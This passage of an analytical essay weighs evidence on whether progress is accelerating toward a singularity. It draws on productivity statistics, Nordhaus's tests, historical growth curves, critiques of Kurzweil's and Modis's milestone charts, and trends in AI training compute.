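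*Summary* (Thorstad and Harris, 2024), a short version of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, uses both the 18-fold figure and the linear gains in chess and weather forecasting as reasons to doubt the singularity. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher at Epoch AI, replied that growth can be hyperbolic even with strongly diminishing returns if AI can do most useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, only a reason to demand a strong argument from believers in the singularity. The evidence supports that limited claim. It isn't decisive because the data on research productivity come from a period when researchers were people, whose number grew by a few per cent a year.

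### Has AI made other research more productive?

The evidence so far is mixed and mostly indirect. The most striking early figure came from a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which reported that an AI tool had helped a company's scientists discover 44% more materials. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

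In a 2026 *Nature* study of 41 million scientific papers, Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but that AI-assisted work covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. The scientists who took up AI may have been more productive anyway. Even if AI did increase their output, more papers per scientist would be a weak sign of faster progress, since the number of papers has grown exponentially for a long time.

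*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled* (Roland, 2026) reported an apparent benefit for drug development programmes that use AI. Across the whole industry, however, success rates held steady in 2025, and development times lengthened to match the longest of the past decade. This is roughly in line with Scannell's prediction that AI would help most with designing molecules, which was already fairly easy, and least with predicting whether a drug will work in patients, where good data are scarce. Drug trials also take years, so the 2025 figures mostly reflect projects that began before the latest AI systems existed. Finding out whether an idea works is much less of an obstacle in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment.

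## Does the economy show accelerating progress?

US output per hour of work has grown roughly exponentially since the 1980s, but the growth rate has been low, at about 2% a year, and has never risen for long. At that rate, output per hour doubles every 35 years. The growth of world population and output did accelerate for thousands of years, but the acceleration stopped around 1960.

### Measuring technology through output

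Chips, solar modules and crops improve at very different rates, so any average of them needs weights. Economists take the weights from markets, counting an improvement in proportion to what people spend on the things it makes better or cheaper. The simplest measure of this kind is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. But labour productivity also rises when a firm buys more machines of a type it already has, which takes no new technology. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves that part out:

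TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

The shares are shares of total costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) supplies figures for American businesses outside farming in 2025. Output grew by 2.6%, capital by 2.7% and labour by 1.1%, counting both extra hours and a more skilled workforce. A capital share of about 38% reproduces the bureau's total for the two inputs:

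- Capital contributed 0.38 × 2.7, or 1.0 percentage points.
- Labour contributed 0.62 × 1.1, or 0.7 points.
- TFP growth was the remaining 2.6 − 1.7, or 0.9 points. (The bureau gives 0.8 because it works with unrounded numbers.)

About two-thirds of the growth therefore came from using more labour and capital, and one-third from using them better. That third is only a rough proxy for technological progress, since it also includes economies of scale and the movement of workers and capital to more efficient firms.

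A single year's change in TFP is a poor measure of technological progress because it also reflects how fully businesses use their machines and staff. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series from the US central bank's public database, TFP rose by 3.9% in 2021, as businesses reopened after the pandemic and put idle machines and staff back to work, and fell by 1.1% in 2022.

### Growth rates since the 1980s

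| Period | US TFP, growth per year | US labour productivity, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Whole period, 1987–2025 | 0.9% | 2.0% |

The bureau's periods follow business cycles and obscure the sharpest change. The economist Chad Syverson calculated that labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, nearly twice the rate of the two decades before, and then by only 1.3% a year up to 2015. In 2016 John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, described modest growth as normal since 1973 and the faster growth from 1995 to 2004 as a burst due to information technology.

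Steady growth of 2% a year is still exponential, so these figures are evidence only against acceleration. If the rate of progress had doubled every decade, as Kurzweil claims, it would have risen about 14-fold between 1987 and 2025. TFP growth starting at 0.6% a year would then have reached about 8% in 2025, but the actual figure was 0.8%.

The latest figures are better but not extraordinary. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), labour productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with an average of 2.2% since 1947. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but the gain over the whole year was 2.4%. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series shows TFP rising by 1.1% in the year to mid-2026. After an adjustment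 for how intensively firms used their workers and machines, it fell by 0.4%.

Other rich countries have done no better. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* puts labour productivity growth across its member countries at 1.3% a year in 2010–19, 0.6% in 2023 and 1.2% in 2024. The World Bank reported in 2020 that worldwide growth in output per worker had fallen from 2.8% in 2007 to 1.4% in 2016. Much of the earlier growth came from China, India and other countries adopting technology that richer countries already had, so even the 2007 rate is weak evidence of faster invention. According to World Bank forecasts reported in Wealth Professional's *World Bank warns 2020s may be weakest decade for global growth*, world output will grow by about 2.6% in 2026, and the 2020s are on course to be the slowest decade for growth since the 1960s.

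### Did the great inventions come earlier?

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, finds the slowdown unsurprising. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was exceptional because it brought American households electric light, running water, indoor toilets, cars, telephones and antibiotics. Many of these gains, such as connecting a house to running water, can happen only once. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet, then stopped getting faster. Computers transformed communication, entertainment and office work, but changed food, clothing, housing and transport much less.

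Gordon estimates that total factor productivity grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.57% from 1970 to 1994, 1.03% during the computer boom of 1994 to 2004, and 0.40% in the following decade. In an earlier paper he asked readers whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or running water and indoor toilets, and he expected most to keep the water and toilets.

His account of the past is well supported. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, charted US TFP growth by decade from 1890 and found an inverted U with its peak in the 1950s. The fall in research productivity since the 1930s points the same way. Gordon's view of the future is much less secure, because a list of past inventions can't show that nothing as important will follow. The economic historian Joel Mokyr replied that computers and better instruments give scientists tools their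 predecessors never had. Gordon also forecast labour productivity growth of 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040, which so far looks too low. (The 2.3% since late 2019 flatters the comparison somewhat, as it covers businesses outside farming, which usually improve faster than the economy as a whole.)

### Do the statistics miss digital progress?

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people pay. A free map on a phone adds almost nothing to GDP directly, and people who use it stop buying paper maps and satellite navigation units, which lowers GDP. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that Silicon Valley was producing a surge in productivity that nobody had a good way to measure.

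Statisticians do undercount such gains, but undercounting explains a slowdown only if it grew worse after 2004. Syverson calculated that US output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace. Undercounting would have to account for that gap, but the largest published estimate of the uncounted value of internet technology was less than a third of it. He also found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, by amounts unrelated to how much information technology they used or produced.

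Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to value free goods by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give them up. Counting Facebook this way would have raised US growth by between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year since 2004, compared with a slowdown of about 1.5 points. The median respondent wanted far more to give up search engines, about $17,500 for a year, which suggests that GDP misses a great deal. But people would presumably also have wanted enormous sums to do without antibiotics or running water, and GDP missed most of that value too. If economists count such gains now, they have to count them for the earlier period as well, and Gordon's great inventions would gain at least as much as the internet.

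Nordhaus looked for hidden progress in another way. If businesses were getting much better information technology than the statistics record, firms outside the technology industry would seem to produce more from the same measured inputs, and their TFP would accelerate. He found no broad acceleration up to 2014. This check can't detect free services used at home, for which Brynjolfsson's surveys are more useful.

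### Does the payoff come later?

New technologies often take decades to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later the historian Paul David explained the delay by comparing computers with electric motors. American cities had power stations from the 1880s, but factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

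Ma (2026) describes a current version of this argument, the "J-curve", in which heavy initial investment hides any early gains. Firms that retrain staff or reorganise are investing, but statisticians do not count most of that work as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the investment raises output. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such investment related to computers and software would put the level of US TFP in 2017 about 16% above the official figure. Even if that whole gap had opened since 1990, it would add only about half a percentage point to annual growth.

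The evidence that AI will raise productivity growth is suggestive at best. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% chance that the United States had entered a high-growth period based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on TFP. It gave the same split with data ending in 1997, when the boom was already under way. That parallel is a reason to wait for more data, but a weak basis for a forecast, because it comes from a single earlier boom. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a central bank staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI has had little effect on total productivity so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread.

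Delay is a good explanation for the 1980s, when computers were new in most offices, but a weaker one for the whole period. The computer boom began in 1995, lasted about nine years and faded while computers and the internet continued to spread. A delayed effect like this produces a burst of growth, but the singularity argument requires bursts that get larger or come closer together.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

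Nordhaus asked what it would take for progress in computing to make economic growth explode. An industry's contribution to growth is roughly its share of spending times its rate of improvement. If computers take 2% of spending and improve by 30% a year, they add 0.6 percentage points to growth. If they become so cheap that their share falls to 1%, they add only 0.3 points, even if they still improve by 30% a year. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, Nordhaus found that the goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly shrinking share of spending. This reduced growth only slightly, by about 0.1 points a year.

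Production could behave differently. In his model, firms use labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, and the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. An elasticity of 1.25 means that if information capital becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 12.5% more of it per worker, so their total spending on it rises.

If the elasticity stays above 1, information capital gradually takes over production. Output is then nearly proportional to A × K, where K is the amount of capital and A is its quality. If firms reinvest a fixed fraction of output, capital grows at a rate proportional to A, and because A grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising. This produces a double exponential, the same form that Kurzweil derived for computing. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and A rising by 10% a year, growth rises beyond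 the top of the chart after about 70 years. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, pointed out in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*, that this acceleration occurs even though the rate of innovation never changes. If the elasticity is below 1, labour ends up limiting the economy, however good computers become.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to US data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats three of them with newer data and adds others. The last column of the table gives the lab's position as of July 2026.

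| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms easily replace labour with capital (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Omitted, hard to estimate |
| Productivity growth rises | Failed | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed, but about a century away | Still rising |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Failed | Omitted, expected direction unclear |
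| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Passed, but over a century away | Still rising |
| Hidden productivity growth appears outside information technology | Failed | Omitted, no regular data |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which his simulation reached when capital received about 80% of income. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and he extended that trend to estimate that it would reach 80% around 2100. Workers' share of US business output has since fallen to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947, leaving 47.3% for everything else. At the same pace, that remainder would reach 80% in about 70 years, which barely changes his estimate.

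The Stanford lab finds "strong evidence" of transformation in the rise of capital's share and in the rise of software and research as a share of business assets. But the lab compares recent values with a trend that it holds flat from 2010, so a share can earn this rating even if it only continues to rise at its old pace. Of the lab's twelve indicators, two show strong evidence, four mild and six neutral, and the neutral ones include growth in output, TFP and labour productivity. Another neutral indicator measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics ends up with the owners of capital along the whole supply chain. That share would approach 100% if machines could make more machines without human labour, but it is flat or falling slightly.

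One of Nordhaus's failed tests, the slow decline in the ratio of capital to output, now looks like poor evidence against a singularity. The lab argues that in an economy running on ever better machines, each unit of capital would eventually produce more output, so the ratio should fall rather than rise.

A deeper problem is that Nordhaus's dates assume the near future will resemble the recent past. He sees no reason for the elasticity to stay constant, and AI that could do most jobs would raise it abruptly. Some investors may be betting on a change of that size. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from AI spending an expected long-term growth rate of about 7% a year, with a large risk of disappointment. That rate is far above any the United States has sustained but well below 20%, and it measures expectations rather than progress.

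### The hyperbolic curve that broke

Over thousands of years, growth did accelerate. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a curve in *Science* that fitted estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly hyperbolic. The paper's title gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date when the population would reach infinity. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that date.

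| Year | Population on the curve, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The curve appeared to fit total population for more than thirty years, but the growth rate showed the departure from the curve much sooner. Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, while the curve required 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020.

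In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the old pattern. In his model, more people have more ideas, which let the land feed more people, who have still more ideas. If each person produces ideas at a constant rate, the growth rate of population rises in proportion to its size, so population follows a hyperbola. The loop stopped working once people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Better technology then raised incomes instead of population, and the number of potential inventors no longer grew in step with output.

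World output followed a similar path. It grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and has averaged about 3% since 1980. The early output figures are not really independent of the population figures, because nobody recorded world output before modern times. Economists estimate it largely from population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence.

Some researchers still extrapolate the long curve. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output over twelve thousand years, and its median date for infinite output was 2047. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one participant objected that slow periods tend to persist, which Roodman's model leaves out, and that including this would delay the date by at least 20 to 40 years. The participant also thought population growth might have driven the past acceleration,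 in which case the acceleration won't simply resume. AI systems that do research could restart it, but that would be a new mechanism, so the old curve can't be used to predict when it would happen.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson reads the same history as a series of exponentials. In a 2000 paper, he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three "growth modes", each growing at a constant rate until a faster one displaces it. While people lived by hunting, output doubled about every 224,000 years. Under farming it doubled every 909 years, and under industry, in his preferred version, it would eventually double every 6.3 years. The move to farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 250, and the move to industry by about 140. If another change shortened it by a similar factor, output would double every one to two weeks.

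This account explains the break of 1960 better than the hyperbola does, because growth within a mode is meant to be steady. Several decades of steady growth are therefore no evidence against it, since growth would look the same whether a new mode was ten years away or would never come. Hanson had a loose reason to expect a new mode within a century. Each earlier mode multiplied output a few hundredfold before the next began, and industry has already multiplied it by about as much.

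But his forecast rests on only two transitions and on guesses about output in prehistory. His fit for industry also matches later growth poorly. At about 3% growth a year, world output doubles every 23 years, almost four times as long as his preferred version implies. Another version in the same paper gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, which is closer but still too short.

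## Do lists of historic milestones show that change is speeding up?

Lists of historic milestones are weak evidence that change is speeding up. The gaps between major events on these lists get shorter toward the present, but people who compile them pick more events from the recent past than from the distant past, which alone makes the gaps shrink. The lists matter to the dispute because Kurzweil used the spacing of historic turning points to estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade.

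### The countdown chart

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. Each point is a major event. Its horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The intervals range from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present.

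Kurzweil's milestones form a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, which means that the gap after each event is a roughly constant fraction of the event's age, not that there is a constant percentage growth rate. A second version of his chart uses 28 milestones. Counting back from 2000, the wheel and writing are 4,907 years old, Greek democracy and the Buddha 2,437, the fall of Rome 1,440, the Renaissance 539, the Industrial Revolution 223, modern physics 100, and the transistor and nuclear energy 50. Each is very roughly half as old as the one before. The last milestone, the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, is 5 years old.

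The 28 milestones come from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant who expects every exponential to level off. In 2002 he gathered thirteen lists of major events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. He then merged clusters of events into single milestones, the first of which is the Big Bang. Kurzweil reprinted the result as evidence of acceleration, but Modis had concluded from the same milestones that change was about to slow down.

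### From dates to forecasts

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), Modis sets out how he turned dates into a forecast. He reasons that a milestone is more important if it adds more complexity to the world, and also if the world then stays unchanged for longer. So importance equals the complexity added multiplied by the time until the next milestone, or

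ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔC is the complexity added, I is importance and ΔT is the gap. He then assumes that all 28 milestones are equally important, because each is among the most important events ever. If I is 1, the complexity of a milestone is simply 1 divided by the gap that follows it. The transistor and nuclear energy came 45 years before the internet, so they score 1/45, or 0.022.

This measure of complexity contains no information except the dates. The origin of life came 1.9 billion years before the next milestone, so by this formula the transistor and nuclear energy added about 42 million times as much complexity as the origin of life did. If a historian judged them twice as important as other milestones, their score would double. Such judgements affect the forecast a great deal, because the scores are close to zero for most of history. By Modis's account, the data depart from an exponential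 only after the fall of Rome, so just four scores determine where the curve bends.

Modis fitted two curves to the scores, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the last, so each gap is 47% as long as the one before. The other curve assumes that total complexity follows a logistic curve, so the complexity added by each milestone rises and then falls in a bell curve, and the gaps eventually lengthen. He converted the scores back into dates by starting from the internet in 1995. On the exponential curve, the internet scores 0.073, which means a gap of 14 years, and the next milestone scores 0.154, which means a gap of six and a half years.

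| Milestone | Exponential forecast | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

In the exponential forecast, the gaps between milestones shrink exponentially with milestone number, but the rate of milestones grows hyperbolically over time. The shrinking gaps add up to only about 26 years, so infinitely many milestones would have to occur by about 2021. Kurzweil has never given so early a date for the singularity, so missed milestones are evidence against this curve and against using the chart to forecast, but they don't refute his date of 2045.

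The two curves fitted the past about equally well except for the last score. The exponential implied a gap of about 29 years between the transistor and the internet, but the actual gap was 45. Modis also had a theoretical reason to prefer the bell curve. Cream stirred into coffee is simple to describe at the start, complicated while it swirls, and simple again once uniform. He expects the complexity of the human world to rise and fall in the same way. But the coffee is a closed system, whereas the Earth receives energy from the Sun, and Modis describes the evolution of the world as an open system. Even if the analogy holds, it doesn't explain why the peak should fall around 2000 rather than a million years later.

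### Missed dates and a new milestone

Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reported that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His 2022 paper listed five dates, changing 2008 to 2009 and adding two that were not yet due when he wrote the earlier paper in January 2020. He still saw nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and took this as confirmation that change was no longer accelerating.

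However, Modis judged his own forecast and had no rule for deciding whether a milestone had occurred. Someone who wanted the exponential forecast to hold could have nominated the smartphone for 2009, CRISPR gene editing for 2015, large language models for 2018 and mRNA vaccines for 2020. None of these is clearly as important as the internet, but the claim that none of them counts is also an opinion.

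*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, ten years earlier than Modis's logistic forecast. Modis has also since replaced his old list with 14 milestones, beginning with the control of fire, which he now dates to 700,000 years ago instead of 325,000. He built the new list from 128 events, drawn from Sagan, Boyer, an earlier list he made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 events that ChatGPT supplied and he edited. Four scientists added a few more. He now expects the next milestone in 2052 based on all the events, or in 2050 based on only the 56 "major" ones, defined as those that appear at least twice.

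If AI counts as a milestone, both of the old forecasts were wrong. Counting from 1995, the exponential curve predicted the next milestone after 14 years and the logistic curve after 38. It came after 28, so the exponential was 14 years too early and the logistic 10 years too late. The exponential still did much worse overall, since it predicted five milestones by 2021 and Modis counts one by 2023. But he can no longer cite a long period without milestones as support for the logistic curve.

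The new list also doesn't show a slowdown. Each of its thirteen gaps is shorter than the one before, and the last three are 55, 44 and 28 years. The only sign of levelling off is that the gaps have been shrinking less sharply. Over the whole list, each gap was on average about 45% as long as the one before, while the last two were 80% and 64% as long. Modis's curve puts the next gap at about 29 years, roughly the same as the last. If he is right, the first clearly longer gap will run from 2052 to 2092.

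Even the date of a milestone is partly a choice. Modis dates each milestone to when people began to feel its effects, so he puts the internet in 1995 and AI in 2023. If he had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the gap between the two would have been 17 years, close to the exponential forecast of 14.

### Cows and chapters

The biologist PZ Myers objected to how Kurzweil chose his biological milestones. A blog post, *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), quotes his argument that cow ancestry has similar divisions to primate ancestry, so for billions of years cows were "tracking along with us". Modis's list includes the first primates, hominids and orangutans, the split between chimpanzees and humans, and the first *Homo sapiens*. These events lead to our own species. A biologist could instead choose the first hoofed mammals, ruminants and cattle, and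 nobody would conclude that cows were approaching a singularity. The objection is weaker for the last few thousand years, when most of the milestones are inventions or political changes.

Human memory could also produce the pattern. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, made his own list of major events covering 40,000 years of human history. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he observed that the intervals between events seemed to shrink to zero within the next few decades, and asked whether this was "just a by-product" of how people remember the past. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he put the apparent convergence around 2040 and suggested that people may give equal space, in memory and in history books, to exponentially longer periods as they go further back. Suppose a book has one chapter on the past 80 years, one on the 160 years before that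 and one on the 320 years before that. If each chapter names three great events, the gaps between events will shrink towards the present even if such events were equally common throughout.

Modis takes this possibility seriously. In a 2012 book chapter he suggested that there might be no large-scale acceleration, and he doubted that people in a thousand years would remember Facebook, which an acquaintance had urged him to include. He now argues that the greatest milestones are unlikely to be forgotten, particularly since his forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent, from the Renaissance onwards. This argument addresses forgetting, but not the tendency to overrate recent events. Two years after ChatGPT became popular, he ranked AI with the printing press. The full entry for 2023 in his new list is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", which would cover Facebook.

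### Why any date can look like the brink

In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's straight line to the month before he was writing and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, generalised the point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, writing that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening then. (Franklin had died in 1790, but the argument doesn't depend on him.) Most of the points would hardly have moved. Agriculture, for example, is about 11,000 years old measured from 2000 and 10,800 measured from 1800, a difference too small to notice on a logarithmic axis.

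A made-up example shows how the axes and the choice of events work together. Suppose one great event has happened every ten years for thousands of years, all equally important, so that change never speeds up. A historian in 1800 and another in 2000 each want a short list that covers many centuries and reaches their own present, so each spaces the chosen events evenly along a logarithmic timeline.

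| Years before the list was made | Event on the 1800 list | Event on the 2000 list | Years to next event on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 1160 | 1360 | 320 |
| 320 | 1480 | 1680 | 160 |
| 160 | 1640 | 1840 | 80 |
| 80 | 1720 | 1920 | 40 |
| 40 | 1760 | 1960 | 20 |
| 20 | 1780 | 1980 | 10 |
| 10 | 1790 | 1990 | – |

Both historians get a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's chart. If they extend it, the next gaps are 5 years, 2.5 years and 1.25 years, and infinitely many events must happen by 1800 on one list and by 2000 on the other. The two lists have no events in common. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), another blog post, proves the general case. If each event's age is a fixed fraction r of the previous event's age, the gap after an event of age a is (1 − r) × a, which is proportional to a.

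Kelly goes too far when he claims that any such chart will show a singularity now. If milestones occurred every ten years and a historian listed all of them, every gap would be ten years and the line would be flat. So a chart can show real acceleration if the list maker applies the same standard to every period. One way to check whether the acceleration is real would be to compare lists compiled in different centuries. If history is accelerating, an old list and a modern one should show the same gaps for the period they both cover. If the pattern appears because people remember recent events better, the gaps on each list should shrink towards the date it was written.

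Kurzweil replied to both critics. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because nobody can extend a line into the future on a logarithmic time axis. He is right, since such an axis never reaches the present, which is zero years ago. He wrote that forecasting requires an ordinary time axis, which he uses elsewhere to plot how many years the telephone, television and mobile phone took to reach mass use. But that is a different measure and covers only a few communication technologies. He also accepted that the milestone charts are only meant to show that change accelerated in the past, so they can't support a date for the singularity.

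### Kurzweil's fifteen lists

Kurzweil replied to the charge of selective choice that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection". He plotted fifteen lists together, including those of Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The line became thicker, because the lists disagree about dates and events, but it still sloped downward. He then presented Modis's 28 milestones as a way to remove the noise.

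Combining fifteen lists is a good answer to anyone who suspects Kurzweil of picking events to suit his theory, because it cancels out the quirks of individual authors. It doesn't remove any bias that they share, so it doesn't answer Schmidhuber or Kelly, whose objections apply to everyone who looks back from the present. Modis's milestones are not separate confirmation either, since at least ten of the fifteen lists are among his sources and two more are his own.

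The lists have the least data on the recent past, which matters most for this question. Modis acknowledged in 2025 that most of the lists behind his original study did not extend into the twentieth century. The American Museum of Natural History's list, for example, ends with Columbus. The chart's last hundred years therefore depend on the choices of a few people. The sources mostly agree about the distant past, but gaps of millions of years between milestones can't show whether technology has sped up since the 1980s.

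### Panov, Korotayev and the date 2027

A better argument for a real pattern comes from a list that Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled without knowing of Modis's work. It has 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev (2018) compared the two lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. Panov and Modis had no sources in common, and most of Panov's were Russian. At least seven of Modis's milestones have no counterpart on Panov's list, and only the origin of life has nearly the same name and date on both.

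Korotayev, a social scientist at HSE University in Moscow, divided 1 by each gap to get a rate of milestones per year, and fitted a curve to each list. The curve for Modis's milestones is

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the year. For Panov's list, the top number is 1.886 and the date is 2027. Both curves are hyperbolic, not exponential as Kurzweil describes the pattern, and each accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates. The dates are also close to that of von Foerster's population curve. Korotayev had doubted both lists, but the match persuaded him that a simple law had governed the pace of evolution and history for four billion years.

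Even if the data are sound, the hyperbola fitted to them also doesn't support Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On a hyperbola, the rate doubles each time the curve gets halfway to the date when it becomes infinite. On the curve for Modis's milestones, the rate therefore took about 65 years to double from 1900 and 10 years from 2009.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks because the gaps range from 45 years to six billion. Over such a range, a curve can explain nearly all the variation and still be far off for individual milestones. Korotayev's formula predicts a gap of about 1.07 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, but the gap on Modis's list is 1.65 million. It is also unsurprising that the two lists give similar dates. They were compiled at about the same time, and two lists spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale would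 converge near the date of writing whether or not they drew on the same sources.

The date of the singularity also depends almost entirely on the last few entries, because moving it by twenty years barely changes its distance from events thousands of years ago. Panov's last gap runs from the information revolution of 1950 to 1991. Multiplying those 41 years by 1.886 and adding the result to 1950 gives 2027, without using any earlier dates. If Panov's next event after 1950 had been the personal computer of 1975, which Kurzweil counts as a major event, the same calculation would give 1997. Panov's own calculation, by a different method, put the singularity in 2004.

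Korotayev mentions a mechanism that could make some of the acceleration real. Alexey Fomin, another Russian researcher, calculated that the human population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's turning points and the next, while the gaps between them shrank by about the same factor. That fits Kremer's model of population and ideas. The mechanism is plausible for the past few thousand years, but it can't explain the pace of events before there were people. It also implies that acceleration should end when population growth slows.

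Korotayev accepts that implication. He sees no reason to expect a singularity around 2027 or 2029, and thinks those dates mark the change from accelerating to slowing development, which he believes began in the 1970s. He still held this view of the pattern when he republished the analysis as *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025). Taken literally, his curve for Modis's milestones would have required events as important as the internet in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, and a fourth in the second half of 2026, but Modis counts only one.

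## Is progress in AI exponential?

The computing power that developers use to train AI has grown exponentially since about 2010, and the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete has grown exponentially since 2019. Progress seems to have sped up around 2024 and again since late 2025, but the evidence for the second speed-up covers only about a year, and most of it is unpublished.

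### Computing power and money

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its answers improve. They measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. In 2018 OpenAI calculated that the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Epoch AI compiled a much larger record and found in 2024 that training runs for leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling about every five and a half months. That is less than half OpenAI's annual rate but much faster than transistor counts ever grew.

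Most of this growth comes from spending more money. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms show how much each contributes. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year:

- AI chips perform about 30% more computation per dollar each year. The logarithm of 1.3 is 17% of the logarithm of 4.5, so cheaper computation accounts for about 17% of the growth.
- Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of the largest runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. That accounts for 58%.
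- The other 25% comes from sources such as less precise arithmetic, which chips perform faster, and partly reflects mismatches between the data sets.

Spending on the largest training runs can't grow 2.4-fold a year for long. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to about $36 trillion in twelve years, more than the United States produces in a year. The supply of chips may slow the trend sooner. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's total computing power for AI had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, their share of that total has to rise by 36% a year.

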